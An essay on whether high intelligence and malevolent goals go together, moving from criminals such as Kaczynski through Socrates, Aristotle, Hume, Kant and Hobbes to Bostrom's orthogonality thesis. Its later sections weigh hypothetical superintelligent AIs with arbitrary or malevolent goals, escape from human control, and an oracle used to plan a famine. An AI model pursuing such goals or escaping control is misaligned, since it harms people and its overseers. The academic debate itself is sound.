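People who believe in the evil genius usually have particular cases in mind. In 1924 Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, two wealthy Chicago students aged 19 and 18, murdered fourteen-year-old Bobby Franks. Both had finished their first degrees unusually young. They spent months planning what they thought would be a perfect crime, partly for the thrill and partly to prove their superiority. Leopold dropped his glasses near the body, and the police traced them through a rare hinge. Newspapers reported that Leopold had an IQ of over 200, but no test of the time could reliably measure a score that high.

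Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", is a stronger example. He entered Harvard at 16 and became a mathematics professor at Berkeley, then moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 others with homemade bombs. He wanted to bring down industrial society, but he also wrote in his journal that he wanted personal revenge. His reported IQ was 167 as a schoolboy and 136 when a psychiatrist had him tested in prison. Both scores are very high, but the gap between them is a good reason to distrust precise figures in stories about famous criminals.

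At Nuremberg in 1945, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 leading Nazis awaiting trial. Their average IQ was 128. The former economics minister Hjalmar Schacht, whom the court acquitted, had the highest score, 143, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Julius Streicher, who had published crude antisemitic propaganda for more than twenty years and was sentenced to death, had the lowest score, 106.

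These cases prove the possibility claim for human beings. Kaczynski was brilliant, and at least some of the time he wanted people to suffer.

These examples are hand-picked, though, so they can't show that the combination is common. Gilbert's group is also unrepresentative, because its members were ministers, military commanders and other senior figures, and people who rise that high in any government tend to score well on intelligence tests. To learn whether intelligence had anything to do with their crimes, researchers would have to compare them with officials of the same rank in, say, Sweden or Canada.

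### When ability and malevolence combine

Kaczynski avoided arrest for seventeen years, and most violent people could not have done what he did. His case illustrates the harm claim, but such cases can make ability and malevolence look related even if they are not. Suppose that the two are completely unrelated, and that some terrible crime requires a person to be in the top 1% for both. In a country of 50 million adults, 500,000 people are in the top 1% for ability, and 5,000 of those are also in the top 1% for malevolence. Everyone who commits the crime will be brilliant, even though 99% of brilliant people are not in the malevolent group.

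Even a slight negative correlation would substantially reduce the number of people who are both highly able and malevolent. If both traits follow bell curves, the correlation of −0.075 that Michels found for psychopathy would reduce the 5,000 to about 2,800, and the −0.20 typical of studies of crime would reduce it to about 900. But 900 such people could still do a great deal of damage.

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann discuss a similar worry in their essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They use "malevolent" broadly, for people with high levels of psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism, and their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They argue that such people can cause catastrophes if they gain power, and that hard-to-fake tests of malevolence would be worth developing. Their argument requires only that a few people have both the motive and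 the ability to win power, not that intelligent people are more malevolent than others. Winning power also takes ambition, self-control and some luck, as well as intelligence.

Direct evidence that intelligence makes malevolent people more harmful is weak. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* (González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) examined whether psychopathic traits were more strongly linked to aggression in the more intelligent of 269 Swedish prisoners aged 18 to 25. Charm and manipulation were, but intelligence made no clear difference for callousness, impulsiveness or antisocial behaviour. However, most of the men scored zero for charm and manipulation, a few unusual cases influenced the result, and the whole model explained only 2.9% of the differences in aggression.

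Earlier studies have had mixed results. González Moraga and colleagues mention one in which young offenders who were both psychopathic and intelligent committed more crime. *Intelligence (IQ) and Crime* (Fegadel and Jennings, 2016) describes a study of 674 American prisoners in which the most violent were psychopathic men with low IQs.

The Swedish measure of aggression may also be a poor test of the harm claim. It counts how often someone has had tantrums, got into fights, damaged property or been in trouble at school and work, with at most five points for each type of behaviour. A man who gets into fights every weekend could therefore easily score higher than one who spends years building bombs.

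## Does reasoning well lead a person to good goals?

The correlations in studies of personality and crime are modest, but many philosophers have argued that reasoning well and having good goals are much more closely connected. They think evil is a kind of mistake, and that someone who reasoned well enough would not have evil goals. If they are right, the possibility claim is false for perfect reasoners, and brilliant people do evil only because even they reason badly about some things. Their opponents think reasoning can serve any goal equally well.

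The two sides often mean different things by "reason", and almost nobody means IQ. Some include knowing what is good, while others mean only the ability to find out facts and work out how to achieve a goal, which is much closer to what Bostrom means by intelligence.

### Wickedness as ignorance

Socrates left no writings, so his arguments survive mainly through his students. Plato, in *Protagoras*, has him defend the claim that nobody willingly does wrong. Most people disagree, Socrates says, because they think a man can know what is best and still do something else when pleasure or fear overcomes him. They treat knowledge like a slave that any other force can drag about. His answer runs roughly as follows:

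1. Pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself, and pain the only thing that is bad in itself.
2. Nobody who knows that a better option is available chooses a worse one.
3. Someone who chooses an option with a worse balance of pleasure and pain must therefore have misjudged the balance.
4. So wrongdoing is always due to ignorance.

To support the second premise, Socrates takes the excuse "I knew it was bad, but pleasure overcame me" and replaces "pleasure" with "the good", since his listeners have agreed that the two are the same. The excuse becomes "I knew it was bad, but the good overcame me", which sounds absurd. Someone who drinks too much has accepted a large evil in return for a small good. Suppose tonight's wine adds 5 units of pleasure and tomorrow's hangover takes away 8. The wine seems worth more than 8 because it is close, just as a nearby object looks bigger than a distant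 one. Socrates thinks an "art of measurement" would correct this illusion, and the drinker would then stop.

This explains some mistakes well, but it explains little about evil. The drinker mostly harms himself, while Goldfinger plans to harm other people, and by this measure his plan is a mistake only if it brings *him* more pain than pleasure. To conclude that all wickedness is ignorance, Socrates also has to show that injustice always harms the person who commits it. He argues for this in other dialogues, but a sadist who never gets caught is an obvious difficulty.

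Many people think they often act against their better judgement. Socrates can reply that a smoker who knows the statistics doesn't really know that smoking is bad for him. But if he says this about every wrongdoer, his claim that nobody knowingly does wrong becomes true by definition, and it no longer predicts anything about people who are good at mathematics or at planning robberies.

### The willing liar and the clever rogue

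Plato, in *Lesser Hippias*, has Socrates argue himself into a corner over the same idea. Hippias is a celebrated teacher who once went to the Olympic games wearing only things he had made himself, including his ring and shoes. He thinks that the honest Achilles is a better man than the wily Odysseus. Socrates asks him who could best lie about the product of 3 and 700. An ignorant man who wanted to lie might give the right answer by accident, while Hippias, who knows that it is 2,100, could lie successfully every time. Likewise, a runner who is slow on purpose is better than one who can't go any faster, and an archer who misses on purpose is better than one who can't hit the target. More alarmingly, a doctor who harms patients on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake. Socrates then draws a general conclusion:

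1. In any skill, someone who does badly on purpose is better at it than someone who does badly by accident.
2. Justice is a kind of ability or knowledge, like these skills.
3. So someone who does wrong on purpose is a better person than someone who does wrong by accident.

Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates admits that he can't accept it either. Socrates qualifies his conclusion about the man who does wrong voluntarily with the words "if there be such a man", which leaves room to answer that nobody willingly does wrong. Another answer is to deny that justice is a skill. The example of the doctor is hard to dismiss on either view, because medical knowledge makes a person better at both curing and poisoning and doesn't determine which of them the person will want to do.

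In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes someone who has made the wrong choice when he speaks of "the narrow intelligence flashing from the keen eye of a clever rogue". The rogue sees clearly how to get what he wants, and he is "mischievous in proportion to his cleverness", which is an early statement of the harm claim. Socrates thinks the rogue sees well but looks in the wrong direction, because his appetites for food, drink and similar pleasures weigh his soul down. If someone had freed him from them in childhood, he would have seen the truth just as keenly. This fits Socrates' view, since the rogue is still ignorant of what is good, but more of the intelligence he already has would only make him worse.

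### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, gives the rogue's ability a name. Cleverness is the power to do whatever leads to a goal one has set, and to reach it. It deserves praise if the goal is noble and is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires having the right goals, so a person can't have it without being good. The argument has three steps:

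1. Reasoning about what to do starts from a view of what is best.
2. Only a good person sees correctly what is best, because wickedness distorts a person's view of it.
3. A wicked person can therefore reason correctly from that starting point and still end up with something bad.

On this account, reasoning can't easily repair bad goals, because it begins from them. Good goals depend on virtues of character, which people develop largely through upbringing and practice. This also solves the puzzle about the willing liar. Aristotle agrees that in a craft it is better to make mistakes on purpose than by accident, but thinks the reverse is true of practical wisdom and the virtues. A doctor who poisons someone on purpose may still be an excellent doctor, but a man who betrays a friend on purpose is a worse friend than one who does it by accident. Socrates was therefore half right, since the virtues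 require practical wisdom but aren't simply forms of knowledge.

Practical wisdom also takes experience, so young people, such as the young Moriarty, can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise.

This does not imply that intelligent people tend to be good. In Aristotle's sense of "wise", "no wise person is evil" is true partly by definition, and doing well on an IQ test or robbing a bank requires only cleverness. But Aristotle also claims that people with bad goals are wrong about something, as a person who misjudges a distance is wrong. That claim is not true by definition, and Hume denied it.

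### Hume and the scratched finger

David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739), argued that reason by itself can't give anyone a goal:

1. Reason discovers only relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and matters of fact, such as what causes what.
2. Neither kind of discovery moves a person who doesn't already care about something it affects.
3. So reason alone can't cause an action, and it can't oppose a desire either, because that would take a push in the other direction.

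Hume's example is a merchant adding up what he owes. The arithmetic matters to him only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. If he didn't care about money, the correct total wouldn't matter to him. Socrates complained that most people treat knowledge as a slave, but Hume thought that reason is "the slave of the passions" and ought to be.

Hume also argued that desires can't be true or false because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent the world. Anger no more represents something than being over five feet tall does. In his view, a desire is unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief, such as fear of something that doesn't exist, or if we choose means that won't satisfy it. Apart from these cases, he saw no failure of reasoning even in someone who would "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

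In the sentence after that line, Hume says that it is equally consistent with reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort. People quote the first line as if it showed that reason leads to selfishness, but in Hume's view reason favours neither choice. His view therefore supports the possibility claim but gives no grounds for expecting intelligent people to be worse than others.

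On this view, intelligence can still change a good deal, because people want most things as a means to something else. Hume would stop longing for a fruit if someone convinced him that it tasted bad. Villagers who want to burn a woman as a witch because they think she ruined the harvest may change their minds once they learn that a fungus ruined it. Better reasoning removes cruelty that rests on a mistake, but it won't stop someone who knows the woman is innocent and still wants to see her burn. Hume thought people do have desires of that kind. He writes that when someone injures him, he often wants them to suffer, regardless of any advantage to himself. That desire is malevolent in the strict sense, although it is usually temporary.

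Hume also offered an explanation for why goodness can look like a product of reason. Some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people hardly notice them and mistake them for conclusions of reason. If that is right, a thoughtful person who behaves well may be both thinking clearly and feeling kindly, and an observer could wrongly attribute the kindness to the thinking.

In a later book on morals, Hume described a "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is generally the best policy. He keeps most of his promises, pays most of his debts and cheats only when he can gain a lot without damaging the trust everyone relies on. Hume admits that he would find it hard to convince this man that he is making a mistake. Hume replies that honest people enjoy peace of mind, and that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation eventually give in to a tempting opportunity and get caught. The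 first reply means nothing to someone who doesn't mind being dishonest. The second is a warning about risk, and it applies less to the knave the better he is at judging risks.

The knave is selfish rather than malevolent, and Hume didn't think most people are like him. Hume believed nearly everyone has at least a little benevolence, enough to prefer other people's happiness to their misery when nothing else is at stake. So a philosopher can hold that reason permits any final goal and still expect most people to have fairly decent ones.

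### Kant's scoundrel

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), argued that morality is a demand of reason itself. Yet he opens his argument by warning that understanding, wit, good judgement and self-control can become "extremely evil and harmful" in someone whose will is not good. He adds that a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him "not only far more dangerous but also immediately more abominable". So Kant accepts that evil geniuses are possible and that ability makes them more harmful, but he denies that they are being fully rational.

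Many commands of reason are conditional. Someone who wants to divide a line in half should draw two arcs from its ends, but anyone else can ignore this advice. Kant thought that moral commands can't depend on a person's wants in this way, or a liar could escape the duty to be honest by not caring about it. He concluded that only one command applies to every rational being, whatever it wants. This is the categorical imperative, which is to act only on principles that one could also will everyone to follow.

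Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man couldn't get a loan by making one. His plan works only if other people don't follow his principle. Another example is a comfortable man who wouldn't take anything from others but doesn't want to help them either. Kant grants that the human race could survive if everyone were so indifferent. But he thinks the man can't consistently want such a world, because he will sometimes need help himself.

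A crook could follow both examples and still ask why he should care what would happen if everyone acted like him. Kant replies that thinking beings can't believe outside forces produce their judgements. They have to see themselves as free, which for Kant means living by a law they give themselves. A law that doesn't depend on any particular desire can only require them to act on principles fit for everyone. Kant concludes that anyone who reasons about how to act is already committed to morality.

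Kant noticed that his argument seems circular. He assumes that people are free in order to show that morality binds them, but he also seems to think of them as free because morality binds them. He answered that people see themselves from two standpoints, as objects that obey the laws of nature and as thinkers who obey laws of reason. Many later philosophers found this unconvincing, and Kant himself took a different approach three years later, treating people's awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason" that needs no further proof.

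If Kant was right, a perfectly rational being would always act morally. But he says that human beings also have inclinations, so they often don't do what reason requires. The scoundrel can violate a demand of reason, just as he can violate the law, without being any worse at chess or forgery. Kant's theory would let us call evil geniuses irrational, but it doesn't predict that there will be fewer of them.

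### What self-interest can achieve

Another approach is to accept that people reason only about how to get what they want, and then show that cheating is a bad way to get it. Thomas Hobbes tried this in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines a "Foole" who thinks it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answers that nobody can survive without allies, and that someone who breaks his word can stay in a group only as long as its members fail to notice what he is like. Hobbes concludes that it is foolish to stake one's life on other people's mistakes, even if the Foole is lucky and gets away with it.

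David Gauthier developed a more careful version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares people who look for the most profitable action each time with people who have a settled disposition to cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. Because others can partly tell the two kinds apart, the cooperators get opportunities that the first group misses, and a rational egoist would choose to become a cooperator. This could work even if two people meet only once, unlike the cooperation that experimenters have found in repeated games.

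An example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose two people meet once and play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and if only one cooperates, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Half the population are conditional cooperators. They recognise each other 80% of the time and cooperate when they do; otherwise they don't cooperate. An ordinary cheat fools them 20% of the time.

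| Type of person | Average from meeting a cooperator | Average from meeting a cheat | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary cheat | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Gifted cheat, who fools cooperators 60% of the time | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 | 1 | 2.2 |

With these numbers, cheating is the better strategy only for people who can fool more than 35% of cooperators. The ordinary cheat can't, and would do better to reform. For liars who can, Hobbes's advice not to rely on other people's mistakes is wrong. Intelligence helps people see the benefits of being trustworthy, but it may also help them seem trustworthy when they aren't.

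The argument also doesn't cover anyone who has nothing to offer and can't hit back. Hume imagined creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are so weak that they could never resist us or make us regret hurting them. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we wouldn't owe them justice. Gauthier similarly accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit doesn't cover animals, or people with disabilities so severe that they can't contribute. As an agent becomes more powerful, more of its neighbours have nothing to offer it and can't hit back.

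Even between equals, this reasoning can restrain selfish people but not malevolent ones. Someone who counts every unit a partner earns as a loss values mutual cooperation at 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual cheating at 1 − 1 = 0, and so gains nothing from an agreement to cooperate. Cheating a cooperator is worth 5 − 0 = 5 to this person. Hobbes and Gauthier present cooperation as a better way for people to get what they want, but it doesn't help someone who wants the other person to lose.

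### From moral facts to good motives

Some philosophers think Hume was wrong about reason because there are moral facts for it to discover. Moral realism holds that such facts exist and don't depend on what anyone thinks. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 28% leaned the other way. Inferring from moral realism that a superb reasoner would be a good person takes several steps, and one can deny any of them.

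| Step | How someone could deny it | What an evil genius would then be like |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral facts. | Nothing is right or wrong independently of what people value. | Someone who has made no moral mistake, because there are no such facts to get wrong |
| A good enough reasoner would discover them. | Discovering them takes a good upbringing or certain feelings as well as reasoning, or is beyond us altogether. | Someone who is brilliant about everything else and blind to morality |
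| Anyone who discovers them is moved to act on them. | A person can know that something is wrong and not care. | Someone who knows perfectly well that what they are doing is evil |

Even if all three steps hold, a person who is moved to do good may not do it if a competing desire is stronger. For example, a man can want to spare his victim but want even more to inherit the victim's house.

Peter Singer offers a reason to accept the second step. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't know in advance where it will take them. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to each other. "I should get more because I'm me" persuades nobody, so they have to give reasons that others could accept, and these tend to apply more widely than the speaker intended. Someone who argues that his own suffering matters because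 it hurts will find it difficult to explain why the suffering of a foreigner or a pig doesn't matter.

This is a plausible account of how some moral changes happened, such as the growth of opposition to slavery. It also suggests that intelligence might make people slightly better, because clever people may be quicker to notice their own inconsistencies. But they may be just as quick to invent distinctions that excuse them. The account also applies only to people who want to justify themselves to others. A murderer who says "I don't think my suffering matters in some special way, I just don't want it" has made no claim that consistency would require him to extend to his victims.

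Sharon Street also challenges the second step, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Evolution had a large influence on what people value. We care about our children, for instance, because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If this process had nothing to do with moral facts, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Reflection wouldn't help much, because people can test their values only against other values that evolution also shaped. A realist could reply that evolution led us towards the moral facts, but Street thinks that biology explains our values better without them. A realist who accepts her argument has to worry that even excellent reasoners could be wrong about morality.

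Philosophers are most evenly divided over the third step. In the 2009 survey, 35% leaned towards the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate people, and 30% towards the view that they don't. David Brink, a moral realist, argues that there could be an "amoralist" who makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them. Psychopaths might be real examples. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 prisoners to separate acts that are morally wrong from acts that merely break a convention. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, although their IQs did. This suggests that psychopathic people can often tell what is wrong. Defenders of the third step can answer that a person can sort acts correctly without sincerely judging any of them to be wrong.

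Derek Parfit argued against Hume's claim that no final goal is irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day, and that he will hate it when it comes. Hume would have to say that this preference isn't contrary to reason, but Parfit thinks it obviously is. In his view, the fact that agony feels terrible gives the man a reason to avoid it whether he cares or not. Parfit's later work defended other reasons of this kind, including reasons to care about other people. If people have such reasons to care about others, wanting to torture someone for fun is irrational too.

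Street replied in 2009 with *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She thinks the man seems irrational because we imagine an ordinary person with one odd gap in his concerns, who would surely regret his choice. A fully consistent version of him would be much stranger. On Monday he would cheerfully book an operation without anaesthetic for Tuesday, knowing that he would scream to be let out of it, and he might pay someone to ignore the screaming. Street argues that once we picture him in detail, we may find him alien, but it is no longer clear that he is making a mistake.

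She accepts the same conclusion about a perfectly consistent Caligula, whose deepest aim is to make others suffer. On her view, thinking harder would never change his mind, and he would have no reason to stop that he could recognise. Parfit thought views like this came close to the belief that nothing matters. But even if Parfit is right, it doesn't follow that Caligula is impossible. Parfit considered the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays irrational, yet he could describe him in detail, and the man he described could still be very good at planning.

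Street's Caligula is also very different from the cruel people we know about. Most of them love someone, want others to admire them, or believe their victims deserve to suffer. Their goals conflict with each other and depend partly on beliefs that may be false, so an argument can sometimes change what they want.

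## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and why is it cited here?

Philosophers disagree about whether Street's consistent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer, would be irrational. The best-known argument that such an agent could exist and also be brilliant is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom put forward in 2012. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal".

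The orthogonality thesis extends the claim that high intelligence can coexist with malevolent goals from human beings to every agent that could exist. Kaczynski's life proves this for people, but it can't show what a machine far more intelligent than Kaczynski might want.

### What Bostrom claimed

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point represents an agent that could logically exist. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker has become the standard example. Its goal seems pointless to us, but it could be as good at planning as an AI whose goal was to cure diseases.

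Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is narrower than what many people mean by the word. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) gives the example of someone whose great desire is to count every blade of grass in the world. A philosopher might call this person irrational because of the desire itself, while an economist would ask only whether the person's preferences and actions are consistent. Bostrom's usage is closer to the economist's.

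The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, adds that an agent couldn't function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years every time it checked what the goal was. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally.

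None of these exceptions rules out an evil genius. Wanting someone to suffer is a goal simple enough for most seven-year-olds to have, and it doesn't require the agent to become less intelligent.

### Does the thesis depend on Hume?

If Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone to act, an agent could learn any number of facts without acquiring a new final goal. But many philosophers think he was wrong. If some moral beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, and greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, a sufficiently intelligent agent might have to be good.

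Bostrom offers three replies that don't rely on Hume. One is that a strong enough desire could outweigh whatever motivation a moral belief supplies. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* points out that a determined moral realist would probably answer that moral beliefs would outweigh the desire.

Another reply is that an agent might be very intelligent without having those beliefs. A planner needs to predict that a lie will hurt someone, but it may not need to believe that hurting people is wrong. This is probably the most persuasive of the three replies, because the objector would have to explain why skill at planning should require moral knowledge.

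Bostrom also suggests that someone might build a system with nothing like human beliefs or desires and still make it pursue a chosen goal. This is hard to assess because it isn't clear what would count as "like" a belief.

Bostrom also takes no side on whether Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, is irrational, because the thesis is about intelligence rather than rationality. An agent might also lack whatever faculty reveals moral facts to others, just as a colour-blind engineer can't see that a wire is red, and still be superb at everything else.

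These replies make the thesis easier to defend partly by making it narrower. Armstrong worries that people who don't believe in moral facts will find it too obvious to need an argument. But the thesis isn't true by definition, because skill at planning might depend on something that also changes an agent's goals, and several critics think it does.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong sets moral philosophy aside and asks what kinds of agent someone could build. He argues in three steps, starting with ideal agents, then moving to human-level AI and finally to AI beyond that level.

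Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward it is given. Replacing a reward for curing diseases with a reward for making paperclips would produce an equally effective agent with a different goal. AIXI can't run on any real computer, so Armstrong imagines asking an agent with that much intelligence to design a smaller one that shares its goal and could exist in our world. If the designer could succeed, the smaller agent is possible.

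Anyone who denies this has to say that for some goal, call it G, no efficient agent can exist. Armstrong thinks that leads to some absurd conclusions:

- A being with unlimited time, resources and intelligence, which wanted G, would fail to design an efficient agent that also wanted G.
- A human society would fail too, even if it were highly motivated and had a million years.
- No training by reward, and no course of evolution, could ever produce such an agent.
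- A rich and determined human society couldn't achieve G itself.

He finds the last one especially hard to believe. If a powerful being threatened to destroy France unless the French made as many paperclips as they could, they would presumably become very good at it.

The second step is about AI with roughly human abilities. People have an enormous range of goals, and Armstrong's examples include religious saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". An AI that copied a particular person's brain could have that person's goals. To go further, he imagines a gunman who forces someone to do a job. The victim works hard at whatever the gunman demands, without becoming any less intelligent. A programmer could make an AI pursue G by building both roles into it, with a simple part that measures progress towards G and punishes failure, and a capable part whose goal is to avoid punishment.

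Armstrong also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate someone else's. It might go on ruining an enemy's country after the enemy had died, because the enemy would have hated that. This is very close to malevolence in the strict sense, and Armstrong thinks such an agent would only be exaggerating what vengeful people already do.

In the third step, Armstrong considers AI far beyond human ability. Someone might accept the earlier steps and still believe that any such AI would drift towards the same few goals. If so, its designers could never prevent the drift, even if they knew about it and did all they could to stop it. Armstrong also imagines an "oracle", an extremely intelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a particular action. A person who wanted to cause a famine could ask it about a thousand plans and choose the one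 that would cause the worst famine. Together, the person and the oracle would form a superintelligent agent with a malevolent goal, so anyone who thinks such agents are impossible must also think that nobody could build an oracle.

A critic could answer that a real oracle might understand what the person was doing and refuse to help. Armstrong would then have to show that someone could build an oracle that didn't care, which is much of what is in dispute. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely for AI that people could actually build, but admits they don't prove it. He also thinks it more plausible that there are a few goals a superintelligent AI couldn't have than that all such AIs would end up with the same goals.

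### Why a strong correlation is compatible with the thesis

The absurd conclusions Armstrong derives are a problem for the view that intelligent agents *must* be good, but not for the view that they usually are. The table shows three invented populations of 1,000 agents each.

| | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and good | 400 | 250 | 100 |
| Intelligent and bad | 100 | 250 | 400 |
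| Unintelligent and good | 100 | 250 | 400 |
| Unintelligent and bad | 400 | 250 | 100 |
| **Correlation between intelligence and goodness** | **0.6** | **0** | **−0.6** |
| **Chance that an intelligent agent is good** | **80%** | **50%** | **20%** |

In each population, half the agents are intelligent and half are good. In Population A, the correlation between intelligence and goodness is (400 × 400 − 100 × 100) ÷ (500 × 500) = 0.6, which is eight times the size of the correlation that Michels found between intelligence and psychopathy. Learning that an agent in Population A is intelligent raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 80%.

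All three populations contain every combination of intelligence and goals, so all three fit the thesis. Intelligence predicts good goals in the first, predicts nothing in the second and predicts bad goals in the third. A population with 499 agents in each of the two larger groups and one in each of the others would also fit, even though the correlation would be 0.996. The rare combinations don't have to exist, because the thesis only requires them to be possible.

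The thesis therefore supports the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have malevolent goals, but it doesn't address whether intelligence predicts such goals. Someone can accept it and still believe that education tends to make people kinder, or that it tends to make them worse.

The word "orthogonal" causes some of the confusion, because statisticians often use it to mean uncorrelated, while Bostrom was describing the axes of a graph. A graph of people's heights and weights also has axes at right angles, but its points still cluster along a diagonal because tall people tend to be heavier.

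### One thesis, two opposite uses

People cite the thesis most often to argue against the hope that a superintelligent machine would be wise enough to be good. Armstrong had two such optimists in mind, András Kornai and Mark Waser. Kornai built on a philosophical argument that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being. Waser argued that AI would tend towards certain moral systems if it started with a few mild constraints.

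A recent example is *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026), which proposes that developers give AI systems a separate layer that checks whether a goal is worth pursuing. Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would do this anyway, since it would look further ahead and take account of everyone its actions affected. He answers that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and he holds that it is true. This shows that the objector has to deny the thesis, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts it. Chang also grants that more intelligent systems handle long-term effects and affected parties better on average. This is consistent with the thesis, which doesn't rule out such a correlation.

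The same thesis counts against the idea that a superintelligent machine would naturally turn evil. Bostrom introduces it with a warning against assuming that machines have human motives. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed monstrous aliens carrying off women. The artists apparently didn't consider whether such aliens would find women attractive. Bostrom thinks an intelligent alien might resent cheats or care about its reputation if its species had evolved to live in groups, but an AI needn't have any such feelings. Hatred and the desire for revenge are motives of the same kind, so an AI wouldn't acquire them just by becoming more intelligent.

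The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), without using Bostrom's term. He thinks people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, and that being clever doesn't make anything want to dominate. He has in mind stories like that of Skynet, which "got smart" and decided on extermination. But Pinker is also much less worried about AI than Bostrom, and the thesis alone doesn't justify that, because a machine with no wish to dominate might still do great damage in pursuing another goal.

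Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an explanatory article for a general audience, states that some possible AIs would make paperclips and others would be kind to people. It adds that the thesis doesn't imply that a human researcher would want to build either kind.

### Reading a possibility as a forecast

Many readers nevertheless take the thesis as a forecast that AI will be hostile. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes supporters of AI safety work for moving too easily between three claims. The first is that intelligent machines with unfriendly goals are possible. The second is that there is a substantial chance of building one. The third, and strongest, is that intelligence has almost no relationship with goals, so AI will almost certainly be unfriendly. Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the first claim.

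Two small online polls suggest that this confusion exists. In one, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. Some may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. In the other poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about what is possible, but someone had already commented that the statistical reading was clearly false.

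The same essay gives examples from prominent authors. David Denkenberger and colleagues, in a paper comparing the value of preparing for food shortages with that of AI safety, cite Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". William MacAskill, in the popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describes a scenario from Bostrom's later work in which the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asks why anyone should expect to hit such a tiny target in such an enormous space of goals.

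Miles's question is a good one, but we can't answer it from the size of the space. There are ten billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers, yet people usually reach the friend they meant to call. How often developers get the goals they want depends on how well they can aim, which the thesis doesn't cover. Bostrom himself suggests ways to predict an AI's goals, such as looking at what its designers wanted, if they were competent, or, if the AI is a copy of a person's brain, looking at that person.

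Even these readings don't imply that machines would be evil. If an AI's goals were arbitrary, it would be as unlikely to want people to suffer as to want them to flourish. Nearly all other possible goals have nothing to do with people, and a machine with one of those goals would be indifferent rather than malevolent.

### Could an intelligent machine think its way out of a bad goal?

Some critics accept the thesis but object to its use in the usual argument that AI threatens humanity. That argument adds the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. The thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving a given goal. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence,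 which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose because the child's enjoyment matters more than the game.

Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI assume that such a machine could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but they seem to assume that it couldn't also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no good reason to suppose it could have the first thought but not the second.

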